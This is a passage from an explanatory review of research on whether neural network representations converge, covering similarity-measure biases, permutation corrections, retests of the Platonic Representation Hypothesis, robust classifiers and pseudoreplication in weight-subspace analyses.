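The switch also changed what the results could support. In an appendix, Huh and colleagues used a hybrid measure that becomes CKA when *k* covers the whole dataset and closely resembles mutual nearest neighbours when *k* is small. The trend was clear for small *k* and became less conclusive as *k* grew. Their data therefore already suggested that any convergence was mainly local.

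### Chance agreement grows with width

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. The first depends on width, the number of neurons in a layer.

Suppose two models produce representations of *n* inputs that are nothing but independent random numbers, with *d*<sub>X</sub> neurons in one model and *d*<sub>Y</sub> in the other. Any neuron in the first model has a true covariance of zero with any neuron in the second, but the covariance measured on a finite sample will differ slightly from zero. If each neuron has a variance of 1, the expected square of this error is 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d*<sub>X</sub>*d*<sub>Y</sub> pairs of neurons, and CKA's numerator is proportional to the sum of the squares over all of them, which has an expected value of

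*d*<sub>X</sub>*d*<sub>Y</sub>/(*n* − 1).

Every term is positive, so the errors add up rather than cancel. Dividing by the corresponding sums for each model compared with itself gives the null baseline for CKA. For two models of equal width *d* and a sample of size *n*, this baseline is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). It grows in proportion to *d*/*n* while *d* is much smaller than *n*, then levels off towards 1.

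Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. If the models are unrelated, each of the *k* neighbours on one list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the other. The expected score is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

| Width of both models | Baseline for CKA | Baseline for mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
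| 64 | 0.06 | 0.0098 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |

These figures assume 1,024 inputs, with neurons that vary independently and by the same amount. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the CKA baseline, but the baseline still depends on width. In the Wikipedia comparison, the ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8.

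CKA behaves this way because each model's table includes the similarity of every input to itself, which is always positive. In a wide random representation, different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so both tables have large entries along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This shared pattern raises CKA even when the models are unrelated. It also inflates CKA when two models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues give a case in which the true CKA is below 1, say 0.25, but the measured value approaches 1 as width increases with the sample size fixed.

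This problem was already known. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a fixed random matrix with others of up to 250,000 columns. They found that ordinary CKA was highly sensitive to the number of columns, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that, with real representations, adding noise or scrambling the correspondence between inputs raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

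Debiasing can also make scores too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when both inputs and neurons are sparsely sampled. This matters most for brain recordings, which capture only a small share of the neurons. Researchers studying an open model can record every neuron in a layer, so the upward bias of ordinary CKA is usually the greater concern for them.

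### Choosing the best layer raises the score again

The second problem comes from model depth. Each layer has its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model. Huh and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. This is common practice, but deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

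A simpler case with one model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher tests each of a language model's 32 layers for a property that none of them has, at the 5% level. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup> = 81%.

The researcher could then accurately report that the model has a layer that passes the test. Layers are not independent, though, because each one modifies the output of the one before. This correlation reduces the inflation in false passes but does not remove it. If all 32 layers always passed or failed together, the chance of a false pass would still be 5%, but if they carried as much information as eight independent layers, it would be 34%. A Bonferroni correction would require each layer to pass at the 0.16% level. This keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5% however correlated the layers are,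 but when they are highly correlated, it is stricter than necessary and could miss a real property.

Comparing two models involves many more tests. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 pairs of layers. For *M* pairs, Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected maximum under the null is at most

μ + *C*σ√(log *M*),

where μ is the average null score, σ bounds how widely scores vary by chance, and *C* is a constant. This bound holds even if the pairs are correlated. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If the scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, the highest of 32 would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen comparisons.

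How much this matters depends on the measure. For mutual nearest neighbours with these settings, the standard deviation of a chance score is roughly 0.001 if the inputs behave independently. Choosing the best of 768 pairs would then raise the baseline from 0.0098 to only about 0.013, and the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16, is about 12 times that. CKA is more vulnerable because its baseline is high and can differ between layers, so taking the maximum tends to select layers with a high baseline. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two problems usually occur together.

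### Shuffling the whole analysis

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a permutation test. Its main feature is that it repeats the whole analysis on shuffled data, including the choice of the best layers:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle the correspondence between the inputs, so that each caption belongs to a random image.
3. Apply that same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the similarity for every pair of layers, and keep the new maximum.
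4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones to obtain a p-value.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between them, so the shuffled maxima reflect the effective number of comparisons without anyone having to estimate it. Statisticians have used this approach, called "maxT", since the 1990s, but Gröger and colleagues found no earlier use of it in comparisons of representations. When they tested it on artificial models with 2 to 128 layers and no real similarity, the maximum CKA rose with depth before correction but not after. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

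To measure how far a score exceeds chance, they also set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the combined real and shuffled maxima. The calibrated score is

(real maximum − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the real maximum is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25. A perfect score stays at 1.

The test corrects only for choices that are repeated on the shuffled data. If researchers try several measures and report the one with the clearest trend, they would have to repeat that selection for each shuffle too. The null is also weak, because two models that agree only on which items show animals and which show buildings could easily pass the test. Untrained networks that process the same inputs offer a stricter baseline for some purposes.

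### The retest on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the 17 vision models, 204 pairs in total. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability rank, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
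| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened considerably, while the trend in mutual nearest neighbours hardly changed. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so its fall to zero suggests that the choice of layers also contributed to the trend. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast with several other global and local measures, and when comparing language models with video models. They concluded that models converge in which items they place near each other but not in their overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

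The retest damages the original paper less than this conclusion might suggest. Huh and colleagues based their main result on mutual nearest neighbours, which passed, and had described the trend in CKA as very weak. A weak trend can still have a correlation of 0.86, because a correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not by how much. The retest does undermine the use of CKA by others to claim convergence in overall geometry. It also undermines the inference from agreement about neighbours to a shared model of reality, which would require much more than a few common neighbours.

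All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. A researcher who only counted the pairs that pass the significance threshold would therefore have missed the difference between the measures, which appeared only in the size of the calibrated scores and how they change with capability.

The 204 pairs also provide less evidence about the trend than 204 independent pairs would. If they were independent, even a correlation of 0.45 would be highly significant. But they involve only 12 language models, and for 12 independent models a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. This comparison is rough, since differences between the vision models also affect the pooled correlation. The language models aren't fully independent either, because OpenLLaMA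 is a reproduction of LLaMA. The data are good evidence that agreement about neighbours rises with capability in these families, but they aren't enough to determine whether the remaining correlation of 0.45 reflects a weak trend or none.

### Which items are related, and how closely

CKA is global and depends on how similar items are, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which items are closest. The contrast between their results could come from either difference.

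Gröger and colleagues tried to separate the two with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs. At the narrowest setting, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance, and they took this to mean that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. This evidence is weak because the uncorrected scores were close to 1, which suggests that almost every input counted as similar only to itself. The measure would then have very little information about distances between different inputs, so it could miss real agreement.

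In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues proposed a cleaner comparison in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They added a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models, the expected share is 2/*n*, or about 0.2% for 1,024 inputs.

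They applied the same correction to 204 pairs, again from 12 language and 17 vision models. Every pair shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and overlap generally rose with model size. They concluded that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole dataset.

But a spanning tree is only partly a global measure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, which may be why the two measures gave almost the same ranking of the 204 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. say that the tree does not capture the full global geometry and that its individual links need not be long. Their result shows that models agree on more than separate clusters of neighbours only to the extent that the remaining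 links also matched. Scoring those links alone would test this more directly.

Their second experiment kept the shared neighbours and links fixed and required the two models to agree on distances as well. Each shared link received a weight of

exp(−|log(*D*<sub>X</sub>/*D*<sub>Y</sub>)|/τ),

where *D*<sub>X</sub> and *D*<sub>Y</sub> are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. (This τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above.) With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. With τ = 0.0001, a difference of only 0.01% has about the same effect.

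Scores necessarily fall as the tolerance shrinks, and You and colleagues acknowledged this. They therefore tested whether larger models within a family still had higher scores. They used rank correlations, which would not change if all scores shrank by the same factor. The table gives the average correlation between model size and calibrated similarity.

| Models that vary in size | Measure | Distances ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.0001 |
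|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Language | Spanning tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Vision | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Spanning tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.17 |

The same models appear in many of these comparisons, so You and colleagues did not treat them as independent. They tested the weakening by reassigning the size labels within each family in every possible way (17,280 ways for the language models) and applying each assignment to all the comparisons at once. The drop from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 was significant in all four rows. This handles related models much better than counting 204 pairs as if they were independent.

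The results at the strictest setting are hard to interpret, however, because the average neighbour score had fallen to 0.08% of its original value. A pair of models with an overlap of 0.16 has about 1,640 shared neighbours across the dataset, and 0.08% of that is equivalent to roughly one exact match. Rankings based on so little are likely to be mostly noise, which would by itself weaken a correlation. The results at τ = 0.1 are more trustworthy, because more than a third of the original score remains. The trend with language-model size is about half as strong there as at τ = 1, or a little more, but the trend with vision-model size is only slightly weaker. The claim that convergence does not extend to distances is therefore well supported for larger language models but much less so for larger vision models.

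You et al. note that they tested only one kind of global structure and one way of adding distances to it, and that other global structures might behave differently. Gröger et al. point out that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence, without claiming to prove or disprove it. Their p-values also assume that the inputs are interchangeable under the null. Several images of the same subject would violate this assumption, and the shuffling would then have to keep such groups together.

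Gröger and colleagues call their hypothesis a refinement of the Platonic one, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) develop this point by arranging similarity criteria in a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis is that models match at the top of the lattice, but its main evidence, the overlap of neighbours, is near the bottom. On the evidence so far, larger models in a few families have more neighbours in common across 1,024 Wikipedia items. Both retests reused that dataset and mostly the same language models, all released by 2023, so neither could show whether the trend holds with more data or newer models.

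## Convergence claims retested on more data, newer models and new datasets

Both retests in the previous section applied a better analysis to the original 1,024 Wikipedia items and mostly the original models. If the trend had disappeared entirely, the original result would have been an artefact. If a result instead fails to appear under new conditions, the first measurement may still be correct, but the claim based on it was too broad.

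*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) retested whether vision and language models converge, using much larger collections of images and captions and newer language models.

### Why neighbours among 1,024 items show only coarse agreement

With *k* = 10 and 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the set. If the set is a random sample from a collection of 15 million, these ten are roughly a random draw from the closest 150,000 in the collection. Two models that have the same ten neighbours for an item therefore place it in a similar broad region, but they may still differ on which of the 150,000 are closest.

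Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small set, there may be only one other car, so it is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large set, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Both are good matches, but they are different items. Nearest neighbours got closer as the set grew. In the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 among 1,024 items to 0.91 among a million. In the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

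Two models that agree only on coarse categories can score close to 1 or close to 0, depending on category size and the number of neighbours compared, *k*. As an extreme case, suppose both models sort all items into the same 100 equally large categories but order the items within each category in unrelated ways. Among 1,024 items, each category has about ten members, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are nearly the whole category in both models, and the score is about 0.9. Among 15 million items, each category has 150,000 members, so the two models' sets of ten neighbours rarely overlap, and the expected score is 10/150,000, or about 0.00007. If *k* also grows to 150,000, the score is again close to 1.

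### The fall from 0.135 to 0.008

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections, first a million Wikipedia items and then 15 million captioned web images. They removed near-identical images and identical captions because duplicates would give both models an easy match. The table shows the results for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B, with the ratio of each score to the chance level of roughly *k*/*n*.

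| Neighbours counted | Score, 1,024 items | Score, 15 million items | Ratio to chance, 1,024 items | Ratio to chance, 15 million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 | 14 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 59 | 15,000 |

With *k* = 10, the two models shared an average of 1.35 neighbours per query in the small set and 0.08 in the largest. The bottom row is much less precise, because a score of 0.001 over 1,024 queries means about one match. When *k* was always 1% of the collection, agreement remained stable. That would be expected if the small set were a random sample of the large one, because both would then estimate the same overlap. Agreement also remained stable for a collection from a different source, which is more informative.

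The fall recurred in six further pairs of models, including one with CLIP, which had learned from captions, and it remained when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again at each size. They also had a Gemini model write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia images. Scores were higher with these captions but still fell as the collection grew. Tests with video and audio, on collections of up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

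Agreement between models of the same modality was much more stable. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35% to 45%. Agreement within a modality fell by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of about fifty between vision and language. Models from the same family should agree unusually well, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which do not share a training recipe, was also far more stable than agreement between vision and language models.

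Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast in COCO, another collection of captioned images, as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 items. With *k* = 10, the median score for pairs of one vision model and one language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They summarised each decline as a slope, the exponent in a power law relating the score to set size. The slope is 0 if agreement does not depend on set size and −1 if agreement is at chance.

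| Pairs of models | Median slope | Fall as the set grows 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained copies of Pythia-410M (4 pairs) | −0.01 | 1.04-fold |
| Two vision models (10 pairs) | −0.21 | 2.4-fold |
| Vision and language (15 pairs) | −0.57 | 11-fold |
| Chance | −1.00 | 64-fold |

Shi and colleagues had preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and analysis plan before running it. But the tool for their main test failed a preliminary check, so they present the scores as measurements rather than as a test passed. The order of the slopes matched a secondary prediction. The table also shows that agreement between vision models is less stable than the three same-modality pairs in *Back into Plato's Cave* might suggest.

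### Disagreement or missing information?

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models organise fine detail differently. Another possibility is that captions leave out the detail needed to pick the same neighbours. Comparisons within a modality do not rule this out, because two language models receive identical captions, whereas a vision model and a language model receive different information about the same scene. Huh and colleagues had suggested that the information shared by the two kinds of input would cap alignment, and wrote that this cap "might or might not be practically important".

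Koepke and colleagues varied the length of captions for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off below the agreement between two vision models. This is good evidence that adding more words of this kind doesn't close the gap, but weaker evidence that missing information plays no part, because even a 500-word description omits much of a photograph.

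The size of the gap depended on the measure. On CKA, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% as high as agreement between vision models. On representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the rank order of all pairwise distances in two models, it was only 51% to 58% as high. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions with the most variation in each model, agreement on RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. This supports their interpretation, because the three directions capture coarse structure.

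Another of their results fits less well. Relative to agreement among vision models, vision and language models agreed nearly as much about fine distinctions as about coarse ones. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine distinctions remain, RSA between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. Between the averages of whole classes, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

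The nearest-neighbour measure can also fall when the models' overall geometry stays the same. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated images for each caption. As they added images, the score for *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The score fell because the extra images became one another's neighbours, with no equivalent among the captions. They treat this as a limitation of the measure, so a falling score alone does not show that two models disagree. The contrast with models of the same modality is stronger evidence of disagreement.

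### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement with vision models keeps rising as language models improve. They used the original 1,024 items and 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to agreement with DINOv2 in the original 19 models and used it to predict agreement in the newer ones. An *R*² of 1 would mean the predictions were perfect, 0 that they were no better than using the newer models' average, and a negative value that they were worse than that.

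| Benchmark | What it measures | *R*², original 19 | *R*², newer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The third column shows a successful repeat of the original study, and the fourth shows an extension with mixed results. Huh and colleagues had mainly measured performance by how well models predict text, and the trend partly continued on the closest equivalent, Wikitext. It did not continue on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Of these four, only GSM8K was in the original study, and Huh and colleagues described its relationship with alignment as resembling sudden emergence, unlike the straight line they saw for HellaSwag. The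 lack of a straight line on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence against their claim.

A negative *R*² does not by itself show that the trend has levelled off, because *R*² could also be negative if the trend had continued along a parallel line slightly below the old one. Koepke and colleagues also fitted flexible curves to their RSA and CKA results, and these flattened over the range of the newer models on every benchmark, which is more direct evidence of levelling off. *R*² was negative on all six benchmarks when they separated recent base models from those with further training, such as instruction tuning, so this training does not explain the result.

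The 55 models come from only 13 families, and the newer ones are open models with at most 70 billion parameters. For vision, Koepke and colleagues used four sizes of DINOv2. If DINOv2 itself limits agreement, better language models could stop converging with it but continue to converge with better vision models. Koepke and colleagues left testing the effect of scaling language and vision models together for future work.

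### What the surviving agreement shows

Koepke and colleagues accept Gröger and colleagues' permutation correction but dispute their description of the agreement that survives it as "local". They consider ten neighbours out of 1,024, the closest 1%, too coarse to count as local, and agreement drops sharply in much smaller neighbourhoods. In their view, the local agreement that survived the correction and the global agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap.

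They are right that "local" has no fixed meaning without the size and density of the test set. But their account of the global result is too strong, because CKA was still significantly above chance in all 204 pairs. Its increase with capability largely disappeared, though this may depend on the method. Shi and colleagues found that correcting the highest score over all layers changed the CKA trend in the LLaMA family from 0.68 to −0.85. With layers fixed in advance, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families they tested. Two of these families had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

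Preprocessing can also reverse the measured trend. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before measuring similarity. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, Shi and colleagues found a trend in nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.84 with this step and −0.92 without it. The permutation correction does not remove this dependence on preprocessing.

The spanning trees of You and colleagues came from the same 1,024 items, so they don't resolve the objection about density. Shi and colleagues also found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined items to their nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but it is still unclear whether they match more often in larger models.

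The strongest defence of the original claim is that agreement remains far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but their own formula, *k*/*n*, gives about 12,000 times. They reply to this defence that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap of about 1% indicates partial, coarse agreement even if it is far above chance.

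This is a good argument against identical representations, but not against agreement on fine detail. In the example with 100 categories, where agreement is purely coarse, the ratio to chance stays near 100 however large the collection is. The observed ratio rose from 14 to 12,000 in the web collection and from 2.3 to 14 in COCO, so models must agree on some distinctions finer than the closest 1%. Some of the rise in the web collection may be spurious, because Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches remaining in their largest collections were near-duplicates they had failed to remove.

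The Platonic hypothesis is about a trend, so low agreement at fine scales does not refute it, but the absence of a trend there would be stronger evidence against it. Koepke and colleagues found that better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when *k* was 10 in a collection of a million items. The trend returned when *k* was 1% of the collection. The first result is less certain because the scores were low. A score of 0.01 amounts to only about 100 common neighbours over all the queries, so random variation could hide a modest trend.

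Huh's group does not appear to have published a reply, although Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of its members, for discussing their disagreements. Koepke and colleagues have since moderated their conclusion. An earlier abstract of *Back Into Plato's Cave* called the evidence for the hypothesis "fragile", while the revised version says the evidence is substantially weaker than subsequent work suggests.

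### Adversarially robust image classifiers

A separate universality claim concerns image classifiers that resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that cause a wrong classification. To make a classifier robust, researchers alter each training image with the change of size at most ε that most increases the classifier's error, then train on the altered images. A larger ε makes the classifier more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

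In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust classifiers learn similar representations "regardless of exact training conditions", including architecture and random starting weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had suggested a possible reason. Many small patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, predict "dog" about equally well, so ordinary classifiers can learn different ones. A robust classifier has to rely on features that are harder to disturb, such as the shape of the whole dog, and there are fewer of these.

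Jones and colleagues used only ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested the claim with three more similarity measures and two more datasets. The study compared seven architectures on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, and four on ImageNet100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Values of ε ranged from 0 to 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the maximum was 1. The study compared only networks with the same ε and training data, using the last layer before classification.

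The claim about representations held on ImageNet, where similarity increased with robustness on all four measures, although on some it was lower than Jones and colleagues had reported. On the other two datasets, similarity increased significantly on only one measure, which is based on nearest neighbours.

When Klabunde and colleagues used inverted images, the result was more general, and similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets. They made each inverted image by adjusting an image until a network represented it almost like a target image from a different class. The adjusted image contains the features that this network uses, but not necessarily others that usually accompany them. If a second network also represents it like the target, the two networks probably rely on similar features.

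The failures on ordinary images are harder to interpret than the success on ImageNet. The ImageNet100 experiment had only four networks, and so six pairs, at each level of robustness, and could easily have missed a real increase. Similarity was also high to begin with, which left less room for it to rise. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with ε = 1 ranged in accuracy from 57% to 86%, compared with 81% to 94% for ordinary training. Some of the robust networks may have been dissimilar only because they had learned the task poorly.

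### Similar representations, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues found that networks agreed less often about how to classify ordinary images as robustness increased. If robust networks were universal in a strict sense, they would also classify images in the same way. The networks' accuracies limit how often they can agree. On ImageNet with ε = 3, for example, the least accurate network was right 53% of the time and the most accurate 70%, so these two could agree on at most 83% of images. But observed agreement was well below such limits.

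Klabunde and colleagues then ruled out one possible source of the disagreement, that representations were similar on average but different for the images that networks classified differently. On the three measures that compare overall structure, representations were even more similar for those images. On the nearest-neighbour measure they were less similar, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

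That left the final layer, which computes a score for each class from the representation and predicts the class with the highest score. In the most robust ImageNet networks, they replaced this layer with one trained on ordinary images, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Agreement rose above that of both the original robust networks and ordinary networks, even though accuracy fell. The exceptions were pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

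This shows that much of the disagreement came from the classifiers, since the representations did not change. Similar representations can lead to different predictions because a similarity score summarises many images and directions at once, whereas a prediction can depend on a tiny difference between the two highest class scores. Klabunde and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that earlier layers may settle first and leave the classifier too little time to adapt to the final representation. They also did not retrain the classifiers of ordinary networks, so some of the gain may come from giving every classifier the same simple training and may not be specific to robust networks.

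### Repeating, extending and narrowing a claim

Both studies reproduced the original results under the original conditions, so neither is a failed replication, but the broader claims did not hold when the studies extended the tests. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that robust networks have more similar representations. The broader claim failed when they changed the dataset, and again when they compared predictions. Koepke and colleagues reproduced the original trend on 1,024 items, then showed that it did not extend to small neighbourhoods in larger collections.

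The two retests also changed the data in different ways. Koepke and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only the items used to compare them, so their result concerns the range of inputs over which a similarity holds. Klabunde and colleagues trained and tested on each dataset, so their result could reflect what the networks learned, which images they were tested on, or both. Testing ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images, and the reverse, would help separate these two explanations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* lists the way test data affects similarity as one of the unsolved puzzles about the Platonic hypothesis. Until someone explains this effect, a claim that two models are similar should specify the inputs used to compare them.

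When a claim fails to extend to new models or data, it is reasonable to narrow it, but the narrower claim needs its own test. Jones and colleagues had already narrowed universality from all networks to robust ones, and Klabunde and colleagues suggest narrowing it again to only some parts of a network. Gröger and colleagues narrowed the Platonic hypothesis to local neighbourhoods using the same 1,024 items that had suggested it. Koepke and colleagues tried larger collections and found that even the local claim was too broad. Their narrower version, that models agree about the closest 1%, has better support because Shi and colleagues have since tested it on different data. They paired vision models with sentence encoders, language models that represent whole sentences, and set the limit for acceptable variation before computing any scores. At a fixed percentage of the collection, agreement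 stayed stable for both *k* = 10 and *k* = 100.

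## Weight patterns in more than 1,100 models: related models counted as many

The convergence studies each covered fewer than a hundred models and compared their activations. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of more than 1,100 models. They concluded that networks of the same architecture converge to the same few directions in weight space, "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". But nearly all of these models are fine-tuned, meaning they are finished models that were trained further on a narrower task, and most descend from a handful of parents. They therefore support a universality claim less strongly than the same number of independent models would. Treating related measurements like these as independent is called pseudoreplication.

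### Finding shared directions in weights

The method is a form of principal component analysis. For one layer of one architecture, the researcher stacks the weights of all the models as rows of a table and subtracts the mean. The first direction is the one along which the rows vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If σ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance along direction *i*, and there are *D* directions in all, the first *k* hold a share of

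(σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + σ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + σ<sub>*D*</sub><sup>2</sup>).

If this share is large for a small *k*, the weights lie close to a *k*-dimensional subspace. Kaushik and colleagues computed this share for each layer, usually leaving out the first and last because their shape depends on the task. In several collections, 16 directions accounted for most of the variance.

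They also tested whether the subspace preserves what a model has learned, by replacing the model's weights with the nearest point in the subspace and measuring its performance. Average accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for vision transformers that were used to define a 16-dimensional subspace, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for others that were not.

The number of directions has to be compared with a baseline, because small samples always fit in small subspaces. If each model contributes one row, *n* models span at most *n* − 1 directions after the mean is subtracted. Eight models then lie in a seven-dimensional subspace even if they have nothing in common.

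### Where the models came from

The largest collection consists of LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter leaves the parent model's weights fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*, to a layer. Fine-tuning changes only these two matrices. The table gives the number of pretraining runs behind each collection, as far as the base models, captions and file names in the paper show it.

| Collection | Models | Separate pretraining runs |
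|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters (language) | 500 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL adapters (images) | about 300 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | 1, with a few possible exceptions |
| LLaMA-3-8B (language) | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-2 (language) | 177 | 1 for most, several for the rest |
| Flan-T5 (language) | 8 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 5, later 9 | 5, later 9 |
| StyleGAN2 (images) | 20 | fewer than 20 |
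| Geometry Distributions (3D shapes) | 20 | 20 |

The vision transformers are the most misleading entry. A caption in the original version describes "500 randomly initialized ViT models", but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned versions of vit-base-patch16-224, a public model from Google. A few names in the list suggest other designs, such as a Swin transformer. The models used to test the subspace were excluded from the analysis, but they came from the same list, so the analysis still included hundreds of models related to them.

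The GPT-2 collection is more varied, and some of the names suggest models trained separately on Chinese, Russian or Finnish text. But about 120 of the roughly 200 models listed come from a single uploader, who apparently applied the same recipe to different software projects. The roughly 1,500 models in the first six collections probably come from no more than a couple of dozen pretraining runs.

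### What a shared parent does to the analysis

In the Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), the commenter modeless objected that the subspaces seem to be universal only to a single pretrained model, and that similarity among its fine-tuned versions is unsurprising.

A simple calculation supports the objection. The weights of descendant *i* are *W*<sub>0</sub> + Δ<sub>*i*</sub>, where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the parent's weights and Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the change from fine-tuning. Suppose each change is a tenth the size of *W*<sub>0</sub> and perpendicular to *W*<sub>0</sub> and to every other change. The cosine between any two descendants is 1/(1 + 0.1<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.99, even though fine-tuning gave them nothing in common.

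Subtracting the mean removes this overlap only if each weight has its own mean, in which case the parent cancels out and the directions describe only the changes. The paper's pseudocode calls for an "elementwise mean over all entries", which could mean a separate mean for each weight or one number for the whole table. If it is one number, the parent stays in the data. With one row per model, the first direction in the example would be essentially the parent and would hold about 99% of the variance. The paper does subtract separate means for adapters, but adapters don't contain the parent's weights anyway.

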